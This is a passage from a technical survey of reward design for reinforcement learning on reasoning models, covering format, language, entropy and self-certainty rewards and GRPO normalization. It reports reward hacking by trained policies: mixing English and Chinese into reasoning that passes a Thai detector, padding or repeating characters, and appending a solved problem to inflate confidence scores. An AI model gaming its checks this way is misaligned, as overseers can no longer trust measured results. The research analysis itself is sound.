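Another explanation is that the starting scores were measured too low. Zeng and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 63.6% on MATH-500, while *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4%. Training with the format reward raised the score in *Spurious Rewards* to 63.2%, a gain about as large as the gap between the two measurements of the untrained model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and traced the low starting scores to the chat template, the fixed text placed around each question. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained model did with it.

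The gains reported for format-only rewards also depend on the untrained model's score, which varies between tests. Xin and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.8% on MATH-500 in their main comparison, but at 61.7% in another test that sampled responses at random. The format reward added 21.8 points in the first test and 8.4 in the second. They measured DeepSeek-Math-7B at 1.0% before training and 27.4% after training with the format reward, but Zeng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 19.4%. An essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu finds similar discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers and official or standardized scores.

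Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from where the model writes its answer. He scored the same stored responses twice, once with answer-extraction programs from public code and once with his own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. On one set of science questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when a program that accepts only boxed answers was used, but by 9.8 points when his was used.

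Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained on mathematics, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared in this way. The figure was 77% when other language models read the responses instead of his program. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no such effect. On GSM8K and MATH-500, missing boxes explained almost none of the gain, because both base and trained models boxed nearly all the answers his program could read. The low starting scores in mathematics must then have other causes, such as the template.

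A gain on Qwen2.5 therefore does not by itself show that a shaping term carries information about correct reasoning. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families. Runs with random rewards and with only a format reward would also show how much the model improves without the new reward. The same concern applies to some of the process-reward results, since the main experiments with PURE and CRM used only Qwen2.5 models. Both papers compared their methods with the outcome reward, which is much more informative than a comparison with the untrained model. Still, a lead of a few points could mean that one reward got the model to use its existing habits sooner in training.

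### Accepting a cost for readable reasoning

Developers may want a model to reason in a particular language even if this doesn't improve accuracy. DeepSeek-AI tested R1's language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its mathematics scores were comparable to those without the reward, and its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier to read.

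The cost can be much higher when the model has to reason in a language it knows less well. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Before training, the models usually reasoned in another language, mostly English. The new method, M-Thinker, uses the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language is wrong} \\ R_{\text{acc}}\,(1 + R_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

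Here R_acc is the outcome reward. R_align, between 0 and 1, is another model's estimate of how closely the intermediate results match those in the policy's own English solution. A correct answer to a Thai question gets −1 if the reasoning is in English, while a wrong answer in Thai gets 0. The designers chose this ranking because they treat a response in the wrong language as a failure.

The table compares M-Thinker with the outcome reward alone and with a milder design that gives 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right language. Results are averaged over ten languages, including five that were not in the training data.

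| Model and reward | Right language | Right answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| 7B, outcome only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| 7B, small language bonus | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| 7B, M-Thinker, one round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| 7B, M-Thinker, two rounds | 96.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| 1.5B, before training | 21.0% | 37.3% | 11.5% |
| 1.5B, outcome only | 15.5% | 50.0% | 8.1% |
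| 1.5B, small language bonus | 18.6% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 1.5B, M-Thinker, one round | 91.8% | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| 1.5B, M-Thinker, two rounds | 89.5% | 44.6% | 40.7% |

The small bonus mostly worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one, which stopped reasoning in any of the five training languages. Switching to English loses 0.1 but gains 0.9 times the improvement in accuracy, so it increases the total reward whenever accuracy rises by more than 11 percentage points. In the five training languages, training with the outcome reward alone gave higher accuracy than one round of M-Thinker, by 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. If those gaps reflect the benefit of reasoning in English, switching would increase the reward only for the smaller model, which may explain the different results.

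Zhang and colleagues conclude that M-Thinker "almost overcomes" the trade-off between language and accuracy. After two rounds, both models answered correctly in the right language more often than they had answered correctly in any language before training. But the outcome reward alone also raises accuracy, so the accuracy lost to the language rule is the gap between M-Thinker and the same model trained only on the outcome reward. After two rounds of M-Thinker and one round of outcome-only training, this gap was 1.8 points for the larger model and 5.4 for the smaller. After one round of each, the gaps were 6.6 and 10.1 points. On the smaller model, removing only the language reward raised accuracy from 39.9% to 50.5%, which confirms that this reward caused the loss.

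### Mixed text that passes as Thai

M-Thinker checked language with a program that detects the languages in the whole chain of reasoning and then in the answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method with Qwen3 models in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* and found that the policy could get past such a check. In one example, a chain of reasoning that was supposed to be in Thai mixed in English and Chinese words and eventually kept repeating a garbled piece of mathematical notation.

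In their explanation, the alignment reward favors reasoning that resembles the English solution, so the policy can keep its stronger English or Chinese reasoning and add just enough Thai to pass the detector. A small language bonus without the alignment reward used the same kind of detector but mostly did not lead to this exploit.

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues removed the mathematical notation from each line and detected the language of the remaining text. They then counted a right answer only if a minimum share of its lines was in the target language. As they raised that minimum from 80% to 95%, the reproduced M-Thinker's score on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the score for their own method, Progressive Code-Switching, fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. The comparison favors their method somewhat, because its training reward used the same line-by-line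 measure. It also doesn't show that the original M-Thinker models mixed languages this way, since the reproduction started from different models. But the original paper's near-perfect consistency scores are weak evidence of readable reasoning, because they came from the kind of detector that missed the mixing in the reproduction.

Progressive Code-Switching gradually shifts a model's solutions from English to a target language. The model first learns from English solutions with 30% of the lines translated. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if enough lines are in the target language. The required share starts at 10%. Every 40 steps, it rises by 10 percentage points if at least 90% of the right answers meet it, up to 95%.

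On a competition-level benchmark, the method's average accuracy in the five languages was 1.8 points lower than with training on correctness alone for the 8-billion-parameter model and almost the same for a 4-billion-parameter one. On an easier benchmark, it was 2.3 and 1.9 points lower, respectively. About 96% to 99% of the lines were in the target language.

Raising the threshold gradually seems to help accuracy. In another run, the bonus grew directly with the share of lines in the target language, without a rising threshold. The policy changed languages faster, but its accuracy was lower throughout training. Wang and colleagues think the policy switched before it had learned to reason in the new language.

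## Rewards for uncertainty and for confidence

A reward based on the policy's uncertainty needs no verifier, process reward model or human label, because the policy computes a probability for every possible next token anyway. Token entropy turns these probabilities into a single number:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose only four tokens are possible. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If each has 25%, it is 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so their maximum is 11.9. Researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in a response.

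Some designers try to raise entropy and others try to lower it. GRPO learns only from groups in which the rewards differ. If a policy writes nearly the same solution eight times, the rewards are usually the same and it learns little. Higher entropy keeps the policy trying different approaches. But models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so low entropy can serve as a reward when there is no answer key.

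Entropy can enter training in three places.

| Where entropy enters | What the algorithm does with it |
|---|---|
| The loss | Adjusts each next-token distribution directly to make it flatter or sharper |
| The reward | Scores each response by its entropy, then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely |
| The division of credit | Lets correctness set the reward, and uses entropy only to share it out among tokens or responses |

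### Entropy collapse

Training on outcome rewards usually lowers entropy without any reward for confidence. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, call this entropy collapse. They trained 11 models from four families without a KL penalty. Within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship with

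$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where R is accuracy and a and b are constants. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. If a run starts with an entropy of 0.5, the drop to 0.1 brings 84% of the possible gain, and the last 0.1 brings only 16%.

The formula describes runs with no attempt to control entropy. It doesn't prove that losing entropy stops the improvement, because entropy could fall and improvement could stop when the policy has learned most of what it can from the training problems.

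Entropy falls when updates make tokens that were already likely even more likely. Cui and colleagues designed two methods to limit these updates. As *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes them, both select the few tokens with the highest covariance between log probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves those tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, this approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

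The clipping limits in PPO and GRPO also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, the limit on increases in probability lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. The same effects appeared in ordinary training on mathematics, so designers can control entropy by changing these limits without adding a reward.

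### Why a plain entropy bonus fails

The traditional remedy for low entropy is to add the average entropy to the training objective, with a weight β:

$$J = J_{\text{PO}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|o|} H_j$$

Here J_PO is the ordinary objective, |o| is the response length, and H_j is the entropy at token j. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two values of β. At 0.001, the bonus barely affected entropy, and average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without it. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The first token's probabilities were then almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the responses were mostly meaningless.

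Vocabulary size explains much of this. Suppose a policy gives one sensible token a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 150,000 tokens. Its entropy is 1.52, so the bonus favors it over a policy that chooses evenly among four sensible tokens, which has an entropy of 1.39. Random tokens also make the rest of the response harder to predict, which raises entropy further.

The bonus also adds uncertainty at every position, although most positions need no exploration. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a small share of the tokens in a chain of reasoning have high entropy. These "forking tokens" often determine where the reasoning goes next, while most of the others only complete a phrase. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them, according to a summary of that work in *ERR+* (2026).

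Jiang and colleagues' alternative, SIREN, limits the bonus in three ways. At each position, it computes entropy only over the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. In the example above, that set contains only the sensible token, so the entropy is zero and spreading probability over random tokens earns nothing. The four-way choice keeps its full 1.39. SIREN then ignores all but the highest-entropy positions in each response. Finally, instead of rewarding ever higher entropy, it penalizes the squared distance from the starting level:

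$$J' = J_{\text{PO}} - \beta\,\big(\overline{H} - H_a\big)^2$$

where H̄ is the average entropy at the selected positions and H_a is its value at the start of training.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The majority vote takes the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples, depending on the benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3% | 39.9% |
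| Dr. GRPO, no entropy term | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Plain bonus, β = 0.001 | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| KL-Cov | 44.5% | 49.5% |
| Updates on forking tokens only | 43.3% | 49.8% |
| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| SIREN without the anchor H_a | 30.6% | 44.3% |

SIREN's gain in average accuracy over Dr. GRPO comes almost entirely from the two AIME exams. On the other three benchmarks, SIREN averages 61.5% and Dr. GRPO 61.4%. Majority-vote accuracy improved more broadly, by 2.0 points even without AIME, which fits the method's purpose, since a vote benefits from varied attempts. Jiang and colleagues also found smaller gains in majority-vote accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B.

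The anchor did the most to keep training stable. Without it, entropy rose too far even with a bonus weight of 0.0001, so restricting the bonus to sensible tokens and important positions was not enough by itself.

### Using confidence as the only reward

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, did the opposite and rewarded low entropy. In one version, the reward for a response is minus the sum of its token entropies:

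$$r = -\sum_{t} H_t$$

They used 35,000 mathematics problems without the answers and four rollouts per problem. For comparison, they also trained on the correct answers with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The Llama averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before | RLOO with correct answers | Low-entropy reward |
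|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.9% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 25.6% | 19.9% |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correctness on Qwen, but it had hardly any effect on Llama. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is less reliable because the model is weaker at mathematics. Random rewards also raised scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its gains from rewarding confidence are weak evidence that this reward teaches a model to reason.

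Some of the benefit requires no training. When Agarwal and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and only sharpened its next-token probabilities during generation, its average score rose to 23.1%, well above the result of training on low entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten updates on a single unlabeled problem. Memorized test questions can't explain those gains, because the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter starting model themselves on data with the test material removed. Ten updates on one problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably made existing abilities more reliable.

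Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a different measure of confidence, called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, its value at one position is

$$-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely. For the four-token example with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is 2.08. Intuitor replaces the outcome reward in GRPO with the response's average self-certainty. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

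| Starting model | Before | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Llama and OLMo also improved, so these results are less likely to be peculiar to Qwen. Random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in the same setup, so Intuitor's gain there must have come from the self-certainty scores. But the method was sensitive to its settings. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem it was given and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts fixed the problem.

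### Exploits of confidence rewards

A reward equal to the negative sum of token entropies favors short responses, because each extra token can only lower it. A response of 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 scores −100, while a more confident one of 1,000 tokens at 0.2 scores −200. Using the average instead of the sum favors padding. Adding 800 tokens of repetition with almost no entropy to the short response lowers its average entropy from 0.5 to about 0.1.

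Zhao and colleagues observed both problems with a related reward, the log probability of the response. When they summed it over tokens, response length and accuracy dropped sharply. When they averaged it, responses grew too long and accuracy fell. When they rewarded low average entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy peaked at about the same level as with Intuitor, then declined steadily.

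Intuitor's stability depended on updating the scorer along with the policy. When a fixed copy of the starting model scored the responses, the policy learned by about step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised average self-certainty, but accuracy collapsed.

Zhao and colleagues also combined self-certainty with a correctness reward by averaging the advantages from the two. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 83.6% and 63.6% when trained with the correctness reward alone. The two rewards can conflict. If a group has two rollouts and the correct one has lower self-certainty than the wrong one, the correctness reward gives them advantages of +1 and −1, while self-certainty gives them −1 and +1. Both advantages average to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group, although the correctness reward alone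 would have discouraged the wrong answer.

Using the rewards one after the other worked better. One epoch of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO reached 67.2% on MATH-500, against 64.4% for two epochs of GRPO. The difference is 14 problems, and each result appears to come from a single run, so the comparison needs repeating.

An entropy penalty can also be used to shorten reasoning. *PEAR* (2025) does this and reports that accuracy is preserved. *ERR+* disputes this, arguing that the penalty suppresses the uncertain tokens where the policy explores. It instead rewards reductions in entropy from one step to the next, so entropy can be high at first as long as it later falls.

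### Gains that reverse with longer training

Several groups have found that rewards based only on the policy's own confidence or agreement eventually stop working. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested three such rewards on several models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, and some runs collapsed. Most of the early gain came from better instruction following rather than better reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving.

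*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method it tried, and concluded that collapse is inevitable. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because training reinforces the answers the model already gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A reward for agreeing with the majority will make the wrong answer even more common.

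*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested this explanation by training on majority answers with and without the wrong ones. When the wrong answers were included, accuracy improved and then dropped rapidly, and the majority answers had become less accurate before the drop. Removing the wrong answers kept training stable, which is good evidence that confident errors cause the collapse. However, removing them requires knowing the correct answers, which these methods are supposed to do without.

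Some methods try to filter out unreliable cases without an answer key. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) rewards a response according to how many others in its group have the same meaning. It skips questions whose answers vary too much, because the most common answer is then unreliable, and questions whose answers vary too little, to preserve diversity. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares the self-certainty of responses at many points instead of using one average for each, and updates the policy only on informative groups. It reports that models keep more of their gains, though it did not test large models.

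Intuitor appeared stable, but it might have collapsed with more training, because its two-epoch comparison covered only about 117 updates of 128 problems each. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop training, so their results would not show a later decline either.

### Dividing credit by entropy

In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep correctness as the main reward and use entropy to adjust it. They treat high entropy as a sign of an important decision. They give more reward to right answers when the model was less certain, to encourage exploration, and penalize wrong answers more heavily when it was more certain.

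GRPO-S does this for whole responses. If a group has n right answers and m wrong ones, and H_i is the average token entropy of response i, the rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1\,n\,\dfrac{H_i}{\sum_{\text{right}} H_k} & \text{if the answer is right} \\[2ex] -1 - 0.1\,m\,\dfrac{1/H_i}{\sum_{\text{wrong}} 1/H_k} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm normalizes positive and negative rewards separately. Each normalization covers the whole group, with the rewards of the other sign set to zero. For a group of four, this gives the following advantages, whereas GRPO alone would give +1 and −1.

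| Response | Average entropy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, less certain | 0.3 | 1.15 | +1.09 |
| Right, more certain | 0.1 | 1.05 | +0.91 |
| Wrong, less certain | 0.3 | −1.05 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, more certain | 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.09 |

GTPO applies the same rule to each token, comparing its entropy with that of tokens at the same position in other correct responses if its own response is correct, or in other incorrect ones if not. Tokens in the same response can therefore get different credit. But the comparison is rough, because the hundredth token of one solution may have little to do with the hundredth token of another.

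Tan and colleagues argue that the policy can't get more reward just by becoming less certain, because the bonuses for right answers always add up to the same total. This holds for the group as a whole before normalization. But when every answer in a group is right, normalization magnifies even tiny differences in reward, as it does with brevity bonuses. GRPO-S then makes the more certain answers less likely, however small the weight on entropy. Discarding these groups, as DAPO does, avoids this.

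The table gives average accuracy over 32 samples per problem, in percent, for Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: MATH-500 | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: AIME 2025 | 32B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4 | 15.0 | 78.6 | 29.2 | 17.7 | 84.2 |
| DAPO | 21.2 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 34.1 | 21.7 | 84.5 |
| DAPO, forking tokens only | 30.8 | 15.2 | 79.3 | 34.7 | 23.2 | 85.2 |
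| GTPO | 34.2 | 16.7 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 26.9 | 85.7 |
| GRPO-S | 34.7 | 18.3 | 80.1 | 35.5 | 25.1 | 85.8 |

Both methods outscored the others on every test, but they beat the forking-token version of DAPO by less than a point on MATH-500. Tan and colleagues emphasize GTPO's 29.4-point gain over DAPO with the smaller model on AIME 2024, when a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right. DAPO did unusually badly on that test, though, and GTPO's gain over the forking-token version was 10.7 points, or about three of the 30 problems. Their methods also included a length penalty that adapts to each problem's difficulty, which could have contributed to the gains if the other methods lacked it.

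GRPO-S clearly got worse when the weight on entropy rose from 0.1 to 0.2. A small weight may explain how GRPO-S and Intuitor can both help while favoring opposite kinds of right answers. In GRPO-S, correctness determines the sign of the advantage, at least in groups with both right and wrong answers, and entropy changes the advantage only slightly.

### Entropy does not predict accuracy

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 8,000 problems. Neither high nor low entropy consistently went with high accuracy. One method, GTPO (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' algorithm of the same name), drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. With it, the 7B model still reached 71.0% on MATH-500, about the same as the 71.8% with GRPO. Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks with the 3B model and ended with some of the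 lowest entropy. KL-Cov had the best average with the 7B model.

This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' formula, which describes accuracy and entropy over time within ordinary runs, while Yu and colleagues compared methods that change entropy in different ways. Yu and colleagues' rankings are uncertain because three of the five benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions and count as much as MATH-500 in the average. The result for the method with near-zero entropy is stronger evidence, since a large difference in entropy came with almost no difference in accuracy on 500 problems.

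Their explanation starts by splitting average token entropy into two parts. If p is the share of right answers, then

$$H = p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1 - p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time, with an entropy of 0.2 in right answers and 0.5 in wrong ones. Its average entropy is 0.38, which can fall to 0.29 in two different ways.

| | Share right | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong | Average entropy |
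|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| The policy makes fewer errors | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The policy becomes more repetitive | 40% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Someone who monitors only the average can't tell improvement from repetition.

Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones at all 12 endpoints. The difference also appeared when Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, and it was statistically clear at 10 of the 12 endpoints, so the tendency of hard questions to produce both errors and uncertainty doesn't fully explain it. This supports the basic assumption behind confidence rewards, but only on average, and it doesn't rule out the confident errors that make those rewards collapse.

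Correct solutions can also differ in strategy or only in wording. Yu and colleagues grouped them by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which falls when a policy relies mostly on a few. All the methods they could evaluate reduced this number, by up to 16%. With the larger model, methods that kept more strategies also solved more MATH-500 problems when given 64 attempts. The two rankings matched exactly across five methods, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if they were unrelated, but the researchers call this result exploratory.

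One run, which trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, collapsed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its MATH-500 score dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%, and later training did not bring it back. Responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most groups produced no update that could have repaired the policy. The model collapsed by either figure, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's results table lists 72.8% for step 3,600 without explaining the difference.

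*What Broke & Why* reports a similar result with Clip-Cov, which slowed collapses but did not prevent all of them. In some of its runs, low entropy was a sign of productive learning, so it recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy. Given the failed run by Yu and colleagues, it may also help to watch response length and the share of boxed answers.

Yu and colleagues used only one model family and trained each model once per method, for one epoch. A different random seed could change which method ranks first, and one run isn't enough to tell how often Clip-Cov fails in this way.

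## Adding rewards together: weights and normalisation

Many designs give an extra reward a small weight so that it doesn't compete with correctness. But GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so even a small weight can have a large effect on the update.

### When a small weight has a large effect

When every answer in a group is right, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight on an extra reward, as with the brevity bonuses that Lee and colleagues tested. If a length penalty takes 0.01 off the rewards for two of four right answers, the rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 gives advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers with no length penalty.

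*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for any extra reward that varies within a group whose responses all get the same answer reward.

The weight doesn't cancel in a group that also contains wrong answers. If the rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.00 and −0.01, the advantages are +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, so the penalty changes each one by only about 1%. The effect of a fixed weight therefore depends on how often the policy is right.

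Right answers can still get negative advantages in mixed groups, as *GDEPO* (2026) points out. Let p be the share of right answers, λ the weight, b_i the extra score of one right answer and b̄ the group's average extra score. That answer's advantage is negative when

$$\lambda\,(\bar{b} - b_i) > 1 - p$$

The left side is the reward the response loses by scoring below average on the extra term. The right side is its lead over the group's average correctness. With 15 right answers out of 16, that lead is only 0.0625, so a weight of 0.1 can be enough for the loss to exceed it. The limit tightens as the policy improves, so a weight that was safe early in training may later be too large. SmartThinker's length weight, which shrinks as the share of wrong answers falls, stays exactly at this limit.

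Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, which does more harm when the extra score is noisy. A token count is exact, but a gap of 0.01 between two scores from a process reward model may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when a trained model supplied dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and exact.

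Normalization can also cancel out an extra reward. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor. After normalization, rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the bonus has no effect.

The simplest fix is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The four right answers then get advantages of only ±0.005. But problems that the policy nearly always or almost never solves then count for less. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers, so it is largest when half the answers are right. DAPO instead discards groups whose standard deviation is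 zero. That removes all-correct groups only if the filter uses correctness alone, since even a tiny length penalty makes the total rewards differ.

### Different totals, the same advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two rollouts, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, so a rollout can total 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. (The values are not ±1 because the paper divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.) The paper argues that the group with totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger update, because its better rollout satisfied both rewards instead of one.

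Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes before adding. It first compares each response with its group on one reward at a time, which gives a separate advantage for correctness, for length and so on. It then multiplies these advantages by the weights and adds them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Finally, it normalizes the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Some runs failed to converge without this step. In the two-rollout example, before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

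A group of four responses with different trade-offs shows how the two methods differ. The calculations in the table use equal weights and a standard deviation with divisor G, and they leave out the batch step.

| Response | GRPO | Correctness part | Length part | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, within the length limit | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Right, too long | −0.58 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
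| Wrong, within the limit | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, within the limit | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

GRPO treats the last three responses alike because each totals 1. GDPO separates them but ranks the correct one last, because only one response was too long and normalization magnifies whatever is rare in a group. If a share p of the group earns a reward of 0 or 1, normalization makes the gap between earning it and missing it 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is 2 when half the responses earn the reward and 4.13 when 15 of 16 do.

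GDPO can therefore score a wrong answer above a right one even when the weights were chosen to prevent this. Suppose correctness has weight 1 and length has weight 0.5, so that before normalization every right answer has a higher total than every wrong one. In a group of 16 with eight right answers and one response over the length limit, normalization and weighting give right answers a 2-point advantage and responses within the limit a 2.07-point advantage. If the long response is right, it scores slightly lower than the short wrong ones.

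*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that under GRPO, a response's individual rewards affect its advantage only through their total. The paper treats this as a fault and uses GDPO to train models that write image captions. But a designer who adds rewards together is also asking for responses with equal totals to be treated equally. Adding rewards fixes how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, and GDPO makes that amount vary from group to group.

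Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from a group in which every total is the same, but their example does not support this when the rewards have equal weights. Its three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so the two sets of normalized scores cancel exactly and GDPO produces no update from this group either.

### GDPO in mathematics

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on about 40,000 competition-level problems. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and a hard limit of 8,000 tokens, which they raised to 32,000 at test time.

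The smallest model learned the length reward first. Within about 100 steps, nearly all its responses were under the limit, but its correctness reward had fallen, which is the timing conflict described in the second section. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but further under GDPO. After about 400 steps, the correctness reward started to decline under GRPO and the longest responses grew sharply, while both measures kept improving under GDPO.

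The table gives results on the 2024 AIME and average accuracy over AIME, AMC, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench, calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% | 51.7% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill, 7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
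| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% | 70.9% |

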